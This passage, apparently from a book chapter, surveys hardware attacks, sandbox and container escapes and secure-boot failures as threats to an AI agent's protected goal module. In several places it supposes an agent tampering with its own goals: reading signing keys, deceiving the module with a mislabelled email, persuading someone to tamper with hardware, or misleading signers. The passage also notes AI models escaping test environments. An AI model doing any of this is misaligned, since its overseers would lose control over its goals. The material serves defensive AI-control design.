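The damage that bit errors do to a neural network depends more on which bits change than on how many. In 2019, Adnan Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan found that flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of a network's 93 million cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. A test with random errors would therefore have suggested that the network was robust. The same could be true of a goal module that used a neural network to score outcomes.

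### Work that the processor was supposed to discard

Unlike Rowhammer, which changes data, another kind of hardware fault reveals it. To save time, a processor often predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. But the discarded work may have moved data into the cache, and another program can sometimes infer that data by timing later operations.

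In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that exploit the traces left when a processor discards work it has started. In Spectre, the processor runs ahead of a check that the program performs correctly, such as whether a request stays within a permitted area of memory. In Meltdown, the processor briefly uses data from the kernel's memory before enforcing the rule that forbids access to it. Both attacks could work against software that had no mistakes, because its programmers had relied on a description of the processor that covered the final results of each instruction but not the traces left by discarded work.

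Proofs about seL4 use a similar description of the hardware, so its confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. Sison (2026) explains in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that operating systems usually protect memory, but using memory also changes the state of the cache. Researchers are working on a proof that seL4 can prevent one program from learning about another through these changes.

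These attacks do not directly alter a protected core, so a goal module might remain intact. But they could expose a password or signing key that authorizes changes to the module. Reading the module could also help an agent find actions that score well for the wrong reasons.

### Enclaves

Most of the protections described so far depend on the kernel. An enclave is a protected area of memory that the processor is meant to keep safe even from the kernel. Intel introduced enclaves in its processors in 2015, partly so that customers could run private calculations on computers owned by someone else. A small goal module might seem well suited to an enclave.

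In 2018, researchers used speculative execution to read the contents of Intel's enclaves, including keys that a computer used to prove its enclave was genuine. Anyone with those keys could have made a fake enclave appear trustworthy. In 2019, researchers caused errors in an enclave's calculations without writing to its memory or changing the program inside. They did this by using software with the kernel's privileges to lower the processor's voltage.

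In 2025, researchers attacked enclaves by placing inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypted the data in memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, and the processors could not reliably detect whether the data was current. An attacker could therefore recognize repeated values or restore old ones. Intel and AMD responded that their designs did not aim to stop people with physical access to the machine. An owner who is more worried about an agent than about physical intruders might accept this limit, unless the agent could persuade or pay someone to tamper with the hardware.

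### A goal module on a verified kernel

Heiser describes an arrangement of programs on seL4 that would suit a goal module. Several untrusted programs each have a channel to one trusted program but none to one another, so any message between them must pass through the trusted program. A builder could put an agent in one untrusted program, the driver for its network connection in another, and the goal module in the trusted program. The agent would have no capability to write to the module's memory or to reach the network directly.

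If the assumptions held, the kernel's proofs would be strong evidence that the agent could neither alter nor bypass the module. Few other systems could offer comparable evidence. The builder would still have to set up the right capabilities at the start, because seL4 enforces whatever arrangement it is given, including a capability granted to the agent by mistake.

The proofs would not cover how the module makes decisions. Klein and colleagues deliberately left choices such as how to divide up memory to programs outside the kernel, so that they had to prove only that the kernel's mechanisms worked, not that anyone used them sensibly. The module would need its own specification and proof. A rule against sending more than 100 emails a day would be easy to specify, but the user's goals would be as hard to define exactly for the module as for a proof checker.

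Even separate proofs for the kernel, the module and the driver would not show how they behave together. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, argued in a keynote summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. For example, the agent might describe a harmful email to the module as a routine reminder. The module could apply its rules correctly to that description and approve the email, and the kernel would deliver both messages as its specification required.

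## 1995 to 2026: language sandboxes and sandbox escapes

People usually run untrusted code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach, and few run it on a verified kernel. Web browsers have used sandboxes since 1995, when they began to run small programs that came with a page.

Suppose the mail program accepted plug-ins written by strangers. One way to confine a plug-in is to run it inside the same language runtime, the software that executes code written in a particular language. The plug-in would share memory with the mail program, and the language's rules would have to keep it away from the scores. The plug-in could instead run in a separate process, whose memory the processor keeps apart, or in a virtual machine with its own operating system. It would then receive a copy of each message and send back the name of a folder.

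Sharing a runtime is faster and more convenient because the plug-in can use the mail program's objects directly. But any of those objects might give the plug-in access to something it should not have.

### Java's applet sandbox

Sun Microsystems introduced the Java language in 1995, and browsers were soon running Java programs called applets. The sandbox that confined them depended on type safety. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, explain that a type-safe program cannot treat a number as a memory address or read past the end of an array. A component can therefore keep some of its data private and let other code in only through a few entry points, which work much like the gates in Multics. An applet could open a file only by calling Java's built-in library, which first consulted the Security Manager.

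Java's original rule was that code already on the computer could do anything and an applet could do almost nothing. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal by Java's developers, the first version had only eight core packages of library code, so putting a check before every sensitive operation was feasible. The library then grew quickly. By 1998, Java 1.2 had replaced the original rule with specific permissions for each body of code.

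### How stack inspection worked

Whether a function should open a file depends on which code originally requested it, but the function's immediate caller is often another library function. The Security Manager therefore examined the call stack, the list of procedures that have started and not finished.

Wallach and Felten begin with a simplified version of stack inspection that has two kinds of code, system and untrusted. Only system code can set a privilege flag on its own entry in the stack. Before a dangerous operation, the check goes through the stack from the newest entry to the oldest. It allows the operation if it reaches a flag, and refuses if it reaches untrusted code first.

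If an applet calls the file-opening function directly, the check reaches the applet before any flag and refuses the operation. But suppose the applet calls a library function that draws text and needs to read a font file. The drawing function sets its flag and opens the file. The check reaches the flag before the applet, so it allows the operation. When the drawing function finishes, its flag disappears with its stack entry.

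The version in real browsers had many permissions instead of one. Wallach and Felten translated it into a formal logic of access control. They proved that an equivalent procedure always finishes and grants access only when the logic shows that someone authorized to approve it has done so.

This proof did not cover whether library functions set their flags appropriately. The stack also has no record of procedures that have returned. An untrusted procedure could supply a file name and return, and trusted code could then open that file. The check would succeed because the untrusted procedure would no longer be on the stack. Multics had dealt with a similar problem by attaching to each address the highest ring that could have influenced it.

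### Reflection and trusted library code

In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public attacks on Java and reduced them to 61 distinct ones that worked. Fifty-six of these bypassed the sandbox completely. Most attacks combined several of the weaknesses below.

| Weakness | Attacks that used it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Use of internal library classes that applets were not supposed to reach | 32 |
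| Loading of classes that should have been out of reach | 31 |
| Creation of new code with full privileges | 31 |
| Use of reflection to reach private data and procedures | 28 |
| Trusted code that passed on an untrusted caller's request | 22 |
| Library functions that considered only their immediate caller | 22 |

Reflection was dangerous because it could bypass the protection of private fields, which the sandbox relied on. Java stored the Security Manager in a private field, and any code that could set that field to null turned off every check. The mail program's permission table had the same problem, since all the other restrictions depended on that one piece of data.

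A confused deputy is trusted code that uses its own authority on behalf of someone with less. The ledger routine in Multics would have been one without the hardware's extra check. In Java, confused deputies were especially useful to attackers because some library functions skipped the full stack search if their immediate caller was trusted. An attacker only had to find a trusted function that would pass on a call. By contrast, only four of the 61 attacks abused library code that had explicitly raised its privileges. Holzinger and colleagues infer that explicit grants of privilege are easier to control than implicit ones.

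The implicit grants also made the library fragile. If a programmer added a procedure that only passed a call along, the immediate caller changed, which could change a security decision. Java's developers left comments warning each other not to reorganize some of this code. Wand's theorem about fexprs describes the same difficulty.

Patches often closed only the reported hole, so attackers could substitute a similar one and reuse the rest of the attack. The number of packages closed to applets rose from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute involved in the study, says Java was criminals' most common means of attack in 2013 and 2014. However, 52 of the original 87 attacks came from a single security research company, so the table is not a guide to what those criminals did.

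### The end of the Security Manager

JEP 411 announced a plan to remove Java's Security Manager. Applets had largely disappeared, and in 2018 Oracle, which had taken over Java, stopped shipping the browser plug-in that ran them. Hardly anyone used the Security Manager on servers. A developer who wanted to restrict which files a program could read also had to list every other permission that the program and its libraries needed. The checks were slow, so Java left them off by default. A series of individually safe operations could also have an effect that should have required a stronger permission.

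Maintaining the checks took a lot of work even when nobody turned them on. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, count over 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. For example, a program that asked for the current time might lack permission to read files, so the library had to use its own permission to read the time-zone data. Few applications enabled the Security Manager, and most of those granted all permissions to their code.

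Since version 24 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), nobody can enable the Security Manager. The developers had scheduled the change for that version, according to Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* (2024). Mullan and Buckley recommend confining Java programs from outside instead, with containers, hypervisors or operating system features.

Some developers objected. Firmstone's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* appeals to the principle of least privilege, that code should have only the permissions it needs. Without the Security Manager, Java loses the ability to restrict individual libraries, because an operating system treats a Java program as one process and can't give one library in it fewer permissions than another. But the Security Manager had offered this ability for more than twenty years, and very few people had managed to use it.

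### Integrity by default

Java's developers have since concentrated on the narrower goal of stopping one part of a program from tampering with another. Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, call this policy integrity by default. They illustrate it with a counter that starts at zero and has operations to add two and subtract two. The number is in a private field, so anyone who reads the counter's few lines of code can see that the number will always be even.

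Reflection breaks this reasoning, because other code can use it to set the private field to 3. A programmer would have to examine the whole program to be sure the counter is even. Three other features have the same effect: an internal class for direct access to memory, code written in languages such as C, and agents, which are tools that can rewrite a program's methods while it runs. Oracle (2023) pointed out that the offending code might be in a library four levels down in the application's chain of dependencies. The application's developer may not know it is there.

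Under the new policy, a library cannot use these features unless the person who builds or starts the application permits it, usually with an option that takes effect at start-up.

Java's final fields show how long such a gap can last. The language forbids reassigning a final field once it has a value, but since JDK 5, released in 2004, reflection has been able to do it anyway. *JEP 500* (Pressler and Buckley, 2025) gives an example in which reflection changes a final field from 100 to 200 and then to 300. Java's developers allowed this for libraries that rebuild stored objects, a choice Pressler and Buckley now consider poor. Little code changes final fields, but because it is possible, neither programmers nor the compiler can rely on any final field to keep its value.

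JDK 26, released in March 2026, still allows such changes but prints a warning. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) confirms that the warning will become an error in a future release. Buckley's slides, *JEP 500* (2026), describe the proposal as the first of three, spread out to give existing programs time to adapt. After the warning becomes an error, an application's developer will still be able to permit the changes, and libraries that rebuild stored objects will have a special way to make them.

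For more than twenty years, if a Java programmer had stored an agent's goals in a field marked final, another library in the same program might still have replaced them. The new policy would prevent this by default, but only if the agent could not edit the command that starts the program. Java code can also alter a program's files on disk before the runtime loads them, a problem Pressler and colleagues leave to the operating system.

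### Python's two attempts

In the 1990s, Python's developers added a restricted mode that gave untrusted code a limited set of built-in functions and hid certain attributes of objects. In 2001, Python 2.2 introduced a new kind of class with many more ways to inspect objects, and restricted mode did not block them all. The developers disabled the mode in 2003 because they could not readily fix its known security holes.

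Victor Stinner, a Python developer, tried again with pysandbox. He spent three years blocking one escape route after another, and abandoned the project in 2013. By then he had blocked so much that ordinary programs no longer worked. Untrusted code could not delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. The sandbox also depended on the whole Python interpreter, whose core had more than 126,000 lines of C, and any mistake there might let code escape. Stinner concluded that the sandbox should go around the interpreter instead of inside it.

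### vm2 and its advisories

The JavaScript library vm2 became popular with developers who wanted to run other people's code in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. It wraps objects that pass between the sandbox and the host program, so that sandboxed code can use an object without reaching the original. This works only if every object that passes through is wrapped.

Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* counts eight security advisories for the library in one year, seven of them within four months. One vm2 contributor blamed the architecture, because Node.js could intercept calls from the sandbox before vm2 could wrap the objects involved. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*, a post on a small security site, reports that the maintainer announced the end of the project in July 2023 and revived it in late 2025. The advisories resumed in January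 2026.

Several of the 2026 advisories describe different kinds of fault:

- In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) described a full escape that worked only with version 25 of Node.js. A change in the software underneath had opened a route that older versions did not have.
- An advisory on GitHub concerned monitoring modules that serve the whole process. If the host program allowed sandboxed code to use them, the code could observe the host's data without escaping.
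- In August, OSV's *vm2* (2026) reported an escape with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An earlier fix had blocked one way of calling a dangerous function but not a slightly more roundabout one.
- In September, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) described a fault in the code that decides which outside modules the sandbox may load.

Even with perfect wrapping, a sandbox could still be exposed to flaws in Node.js itself. *Node.js Brotli Decoder Bug Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Node.js developers fixed ten flaws in October. One flaw, in the decompression code, could let an attacker who supplied the compressed data run their own instructions.

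### Many paths to the same place

Sandboxes for Java, Python and JavaScript failed for much the same reason. An ordinary object can lead to other objects, such as its class, the functions that work on it, or the error that results from misusing it. Usually, at least one chain of these links reaches the runtime's internals. The sandbox's designer has to block every such chain, because an attacker needs only one.

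The chance that every check in a library is correct falls as the library grows. Suppose 1,000 methods each contain a check, and each check has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The probability that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Real mistakes are not independent, and many would be harmless, but every new feature still adds more to examine. Reflection features are the riskiest, because they are designed to make internals reachable. 3-Lisp took this to the extreme with its tower, in which any code could reach the level that interpreted it.

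### Starting with nothing

The object-capability approach instead starts code with no access to anything outside itself. Code can use an object only if it created the object or received it from code that already had it. The mail program might give a plug-in one message and one function for choosing a folder. The plug-in would have no global list of files to search, and neither object would give it access to the scores. A programmer could work out the most the plug-in could do by examining those two objects and everything reachable through them.

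Hardened JavaScript applies this approach to an existing language. Before any untrusted code runs, it freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that one plug-in cannot change how lists work for everyone else. It then runs each plug-in in a compartment with its own global variables, which give no access to the network or the file system unless the host supplies it. A plug-in can still loop forever, and a fault in the JavaScript engine could let it escape its compartment.

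Adding capabilities to a library that was not designed for them does not make it secure, because their protection depends on controlling which code receives the powerful objects. Java took roughly this approach with its restricted internal classes, since code that got hold of one could use it without any further check. Holzinger and colleagues found that these classes kept leaking through trusted code, and recommended proper permission checks instead.

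WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers have supported since 2017, removes most of the links. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory, and its addresses are positions within that block. If the block has 65,536 bytes and the module tries to read position 70,000, the module stops. It can call only the outside functions that the host has listed, and it has no way to name anything else.

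The host must still translate the module into the processor's own instructions correctly. *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported two translation mistakes in the compiler of Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime. One affected only 64-bit Arm processors. Either could have let a module escape, even though the design of WebAssembly was sound.

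Browser makers now assume that their language sandboxes will sometimes fail. Google's Chrome runs web pages in processes with very few permissions, which can get files and other resources only through a more privileged process. Since 2018, Chrome on desktop computers has also put different websites in separate processes, partly because Spectre could let a page read anything in its own process. Google estimated that this would use 10% to 13% more memory. As a result, an attacker who exploits a fault in the JavaScript engine controls one confined process, and usually needs a second fault to reach the rest of the computer.

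### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

Java's developers now recommend containers, and many people use them to run AI agents too. A container is a group of processes that the operating system limits to certain files, networks and other resources. Containers share the host's kernel, so a fault in that kernel can let a process get past those limits. In 2022, for example, Linux developers fixed a fault that let a program overwrite data from files it was only allowed to read.

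The tools that start and manage containers have caused other escapes, because they work on both sides of the boundary with high privileges. In 2019, the maintainers of runc, one of these tools, warned that code in a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc. In 2024, they reported that runc had accidentally left a container with an open reference to a host directory, a capability the container should never have received.

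Some sandbox escapes exploit kinds of faults that have been known for decades. In 2024, Nvidia disclosed that its tool for giving containers access to graphics processors checked something and used it later, so a malicious container could change it in between and reach the host's files. The MIT auditors had found the same kind of mistake in the Multics supervisor in 1973. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in 2025.

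A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it shares less with the host. But it still needs disks, screens and network cards, which the host usually imitates in software. In 2015, researchers found a fault in the imitation floppy disk drive of QEMU, a program that several virtual-machine systems used. The fault had been there since 2004, and on some systems the faulty code stayed active even after an administrator had removed the drive. In March 2025, Broadcom reported another check-then-use fault in its VMware products. An administrator inside a virtual machine could use it to run code on the host, and Broadcom had information suggesting that attackers already had.

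Other escapes need only a permissive configuration, not a software fault. An administrator can give a container access to the service that manages all the containers on a machine, often for convenience, and code in the container can then request almost anything from that service.

### Flaws found by AI

AI models have made such faults much easier to find. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

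The share also depends on what attackers want and how much effort they will spend. A capable agent trying to get around one particular core would not need a fault that was useful against millions of computers.

Repairing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. A maintainer has to confirm each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it, so finding the flaw may be the fastest step.

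In a small system, finding more faults can eventually make the core safer. The maintainers of seL4 and Lean's kernel repaired the faults that AI found in 2026, and had only a few thousand lines to search for others. Nobody can search a browser, a Java runtime or the Linux kernel as thoroughly. When vm2's maintainers fixed one escape, they had little idea how many remained.

A goal module of 400 flawless lines would therefore be only as hard to alter as the software beneath it. If it ran in the same runtime as the agent, its trusted computing base would include the whole runtime, the libraries loaded alongside it and the operating system. Moving the module to a separate process or machine, with a simple message format, would remove much of that software from the trusted base. A single fault in the agent's runtime would then no longer be enough to alter the module. These precautions matter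 more now that some AI models have found ways out of their test environments.

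## 1997 to 2026: secure boot and cores fixed in read-only memory

A kernel can protect a goal module only if the computer has loaded the right kernel. On Multics, anyone who altered the software that went onto the start-up tape would control the next session. Personal computers of the 1990s had a similar weakness, because their start-up code ran whatever program it found on the disk without checking whether anyone had changed it.

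Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it. The first stage, which engineers call the root of trust, has no earlier stage to check it. Manufacturers often put this first stage in read-only memory, so it is the closest thing in an ordinary computer to a core that no software can alter.

### The AEGIS chain

AEGIS, an early secure boot design for PCs from the University of Pennsylvania, divided start-up into levels (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1996, *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*).

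| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | A small section of trusted start-up code, with signatures, certificates and recovery code |
| 1 | The rest of the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC |
| 2 | Firmware on expansion cards, such as video cards |
| 3 | The boot block, a short program on the disk that loads the operating system |
| 4 | The operating system |
| 5 | Users' programs and other computers on the network |

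Before running the software at Levels 1 to 4, AEGIS computes its hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the software. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of software with the same hash. AEGIS then compares the hash with a digital signature. Whoever approved the software made the signature with a private key, and the computer checks it with a matching public key. The public key can't make signatures, so it does no harm if attackers read it. But if they could replace it with their own, they could approve any software, so it has to be inside the protected core.

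Let Iₙ be true if level n is intact, and let Vₙ(Lₙ₊₁) be true if level n's check of the next level succeeds. In the ideal form of the chain:

I₀ = true

Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ and Vₙ(Lₙ₊₁)

Level 3, for example, is intact only if Level 0 is intact and the checks of Levels 1, 2 and 3 all succeed. AEGIS assumes that Level 0 is intact and that nobody has replaced the motherboard, the processor or the trusted part of the BIOS.

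Designers of earlier secure systems had often put all the start-up code in the trusted computing base. Arbaugh and colleagues thought this gave users a false sense of security and was unnecessary, since only Level 0 had to be trusted without a check. They estimated from published benchmarks that the checks would add about a sixth of a second to start-up on a 90-megahertz Pentium. They had no finished prototype to measure because they had trouble obtaining the BIOS source code.

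Secure boot designers also had to decide what should happen when a check failed. A computer that continued with a warning might run malicious code, but if it stopped, an attacker could disable it by damaging a single component. AEGIS instead fetches a good copy of the failed component from a memory card or another computer, and restarts if the damage was outside the BIOS. *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the two computers first prove their identities to each other. If no good copy is available after several attempts, the user's policy determines whether the machine stops or continues in a limited way. The builder of an AI agent would face the same choice if the agent's goal module failed a check, and stopping would be safe only if nothing important depended on the agent.

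### UEFI Secure Boot

Newer PCs use UEFI, a firmware standard that replaced the BIOS. Its form of secure boot reached most consumers with Windows 8 in 2012. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes two lists and the keys that control them:

- The allowed list, DB, identifies software that may run before the operating system starts.
- The forbidden list, DBX, identifies software that may not run, even if DB would allow it.
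- Key Enrollment Keys, or KEKs, authorize changes to both lists. Microsoft usually holds one, and the computer's manufacturer may hold others.
- The Platform Key, which typically belongs to the manufacturer, authorizes changes to the KEKs.

When a PC starts Windows, the firmware checks that the Windows boot manager is signed under a certificate in DB and that DBX does not forbid it. The boot manager then checks the Windows kernel, which checks the drivers. Linux usually starts through a shim, a small program that Microsoft signs and that contains a Linux distributor's public key. The shim uses that key to check the next program, so by signing one shim, Microsoft extends trust to everything the distributor signs.

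DB and DBX work like the mail program's permission table, and the keys determine who can write to them. The lists have to change over time because manufacturers release new software and researchers find flaws in old software that DB still allows.

### Measured boot

Measured boot does not stop anything from running. It records what ran, in a form that later software cannot erase, and many PCs use it alongside secure boot. The record is in a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a component with its own protected registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of the registers used for this purpose. It can only submit a measurement, usually the hash of the next stage, and the TPM then calculates:

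new register = hash(old register, measurement)

The register starts at zero when the computer is switched on. If three stages have measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, its values are:

R₁ = hash(0, m₁)

R₂ = hash(R₁, m₂)

R₃ = hash(R₂, m₃)

A toy hash function could multiply the old register value by 31, add the measurement, and keep the last three digits. In this example, the normal measurements are 412, 87 and 655, and an attacker alters the second stage, changing its measurement from 87 to 88.

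| Stage | Normal start | Altered second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × 31 + 412 = 412, so the register holds 412 | The same, 412 |
| 2 | 412 × 31 + 87 = 12,859, so it holds 859 | 412 × 31 + 88 = 12,860, so it holds 860 |
| 3 | 859 × 31 + 655 = 27,284, so it holds 284 | 860 × 31 + 655 = 27,315, so it holds 315 |

Each stage submits the next stage's measurement before running that stage, so the first stage recorded the altered second stage before the second stage gained control. The altered stage could still submit a false measurement of the third stage. With the toy function, submitting 624 instead of 655 would bring the register back to 284 and hide the change. With a real hash function, such as SHA-256, finding such a number is impractical.

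A record is useful only if someone compares it with the expected value. A TPM can sign the register's value for another computer, which decides whether to trust the machine. It can also hold a disk encryption key and release it only if the register holds the expected value. Legitimate updates change the value too, which is why a PC sometimes asks for a recovery key after a firmware update. An outside service could use the same method to withhold passwords from an agent unless the register showed that the agent had started with an approved goal module. The service would still rely on the first stage to measure the second accurately.

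### Signed software with a flaw

In July 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the program that starts most Linux systems. GRUB reads its settings from a file that administrators can edit, so distributors usually did not sign it. GRUB mishandled overlong text in this file, so an attacker with administrator privileges could edit it to run other code before the operating system started and gain control beneath it. Secure boot did not prevent this because GRUB itself was unaltered and its signature was valid.

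Even after a corrected GRUB was released, an attacker could reinstall an old version, so DBX had to block the old versions. The shim's developers later calculated that this one incident added three certificates and 150 hashes to DBX on ordinary PCs, taking up about a third of the space typically available. Arbaugh and colleagues had warned in 1997 that revocation lists would take up significant space in a computer's permanent storage. Some of the first updates for BootHole also left Linux machines unable to start.

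BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling for about $5,000 in 2022, showed that attackers did put old versions back. It brought its own copies of genuine Windows start-up programs, which contained a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Secure boot accepted these old copies because Microsoft's signature on them was still valid and DBX, the list of revoked software, did not include them. The security company ESET confirmed in March 2023 that BlackLotus could get past secure boot even on a fully updated Windows 11 computer.

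Blocking the old programs would disable the recovery discs, installation drives and backups that contained them. Microsoft released a revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default so that administrators could update their discs and drives first.

Signed programs can also remain dangerous because people forget about them. Harper (2026), in *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years*, describes outdated shims that could be used to bypass secure boot. Attackers did not need a new vulnerability to use them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws to gain access*, reports that there were almost a dozen and that DBX now blocks them. Anyone who signs software for a protected core therefore needs a complete record of what they have signed and a way to revoke each item.

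### Keys that were not secret

A chain of signatures also depends on keeping the private keys secret. In July 2024, the security company Binarly disclosed a problem it called PKfail. A firmware supplier had provided PC manufacturers with Platform Keys meant only for testing, some with "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The manufacturers were supposed to replace these keys, but hundreds of models went on sale with them. Someone had also published the private half of one key on a code-sharing site.

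Anyone with that private key and enough access to an affected computer could authorize a new KEK, use it to add their own certificate to DB, and run their own start-up code. The cryptography and the checks would still work as designed. This is the kind of management blunder that Anderson and Needham found behind most failures in banks and utility meters. To fix it, each manufacturer had to issue new firmware for each model, including models it might no longer support.

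Similar mistakes happen with keys that identify websites. In October 2026, *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* in Tom's Hardware reported a leak that let attackers impersonate any domain to software that still trusted the certificates. If signatures protected a goal module, its trusted computing base would include every person and machine with access to the signing key. An agent that could search its company's code and files might find such a key without breaking into anything.

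### A flaw in memory that nobody can rewrite

Putting the root of trust in read-only memory protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from fixing its flaws. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's iPhones. The boot ROM is built into the chip and checks the next stage of software each time the phone starts. Its code for receiving data over USB kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. This flaw affected every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, hundreds of millions of devices.

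Apple's chips from 2018 onwards did not have the flaw, but the company could not fix the phones it had already sold. The harm was limited because an attacker needed to connect a cable to the phone, and the attack did not give them the owner's passcode. Its effects ended when the phone restarted, because the boot ROM was unchanged and checked the next stage again.

The attacker only had to supply input that the boot ROM's designers had not handled properly, without changing any of the ROM's instructions.

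### What happened when the certificates expired

Microsoft's original secure boot certificates dated from 2011, and the company always intended to replace them. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) explains that keys need periodic replacement as cryptography changes. The first certificate expired on June 24, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot security deadline arrives today* (2026).

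Computers without the new certificates kept working. Microsoft had said that February, in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), that they would start normally and still receive ordinary Windows updates, but would no longer receive new versions of the boot manager, additions to DBX or fixes for flaws in the early start-up process. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported the same outcome in October, when all the 2011 certificates had expired.

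The loss of DBX updates is probably the most serious effect. Eclypsium, the security company that found BootHole, points out that the expired KEK let Windows Update add entries to DB and DBX. If researchers find another flaw like BootHole next year, a computer without the replacement KEK will still trust the faulty program.

The 1997 AEGIS design treated an expired certificate as a failed check, so the computer had to look for a replacement before running the component. PCs with UEFI keep working after a certificate expires. This avoids shutting down huge numbers of machines on the same day, but an owner may not notice that their computer's protection has stopped improving.

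Most computers received the new certificates automatically, but some also needed new firmware, which manufacturers may provide only for models they still support. Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks* says that Windows 10 users need extended support to get the certificates. It also warns that resetting a PC's firmware can leave the machine unable to start. A reset can restore the original DB, which lacks the certificate for the newer boot manager.

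Windows Update has its own certificates, which Microsoft will replace during 2027, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026). A computer that misses this change could lose access to later security fixes, so someone may need to repair a machine by hand if it has been in storage for long enough.

### Ageing algorithms

A signature check can also weaken as people find better ways to defeat it. AEGIS's designers based their time estimate on a hash function called MD5 and a 1024-bit RSA key. In 2004, researchers showed how to find two files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker can then get a harmless file signed and transfer the signature to a harmful one. In 2012, malware called Flame used this kind of trick to make fake Windows updates appear to come from Microsoft. The 1997 version of AEGIS used another hash function, SHA-1, and researchers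 found the first two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic found the primes of RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) credits Claude with helping. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 years of processing time on graphics processors, which implies that about 1,100 of them were running at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on these processors.

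The 2020 record was for an 829-bit number. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring it took about 2,700 years of processing on ordinary processor cores, spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months. A graphics processor and a single core are too different to compare the totals directly, but the 2026 calculation dealt with a larger number in much less time.

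Microsoft's 2011 certificates use 2048-bit keys, which ordinary computers still cannot break, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Keys of 1024 bits are more vulnerable. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents and a group of cryptographers made it easier to forge signatures made with them, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. A chip with a 1024-bit public key in read-only memory could not replace it. Even if the designer's choice was reasonable in 1997, the owner might have a core that accepts forged software thirty years later.

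### The dilemma of updating a fixed core

The owner of an updatable core has to protect the update process, including the signing keys, the people who hold them and the machines that build the software. Karger and Schell's trap door, for example, reached the Pentagon through Honeywell's normal distribution process. But when a core cannot be updated, its mistakes are permanent, as they were in Apple's boot ROM. Engineers can reduce this tradeoff in several ways, but they cannot eliminate it.

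One approach is to keep only enough code in read-only memory to check the next stage, which the manufacturer can replace when necessary. This was the purpose of Level 0 in AEGIS. But the fixed code tends to grow for good reasons. Apple's boot ROM needed USB code so that people could restore a phone whose other software was damaged, and that code contained the flaw.

Version counters guard against attackers who reinstall old software. Suppose version 7 of a boot program has a flaw that version 8 corrects, and both have valid signatures. After version 8 has started successfully, the device raises a stored counter to 8 and then rejects any lower version. Nobody must be able to lower the counter, so some chips record it in fuses that can be blown but not restored. The disadvantage is that the owner cannot go back to version 7 if version 8 has a worse fault. After BootHole, Linux developers adopted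 a similar idea by giving each boot program a generation number. A single entry can now block every GRUB below a certain generation, whereas DBX had needed a long list of hashes.

A manufacturer can also install several public keys and a way to disable each one permanently. If a private key leaks, the device can disable the matching public key and rely on another. But if any one key can approve an update, each extra key gives attackers another target. Some update systems require signatures from several people, such as any three out of five, so that one stolen key is not enough. Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder, but lost keys are then more likely to block a genuine repair.

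The builder of a goal module could store the rule for approving changes in read-only memory and leave the goals themselves open to correction. The builder would then depend on the signers to understand the changes they approve. An agent that could mislead three of the five signers could obtain valid signatures for a change to its own goals.

### What secure boot leaves unchecked

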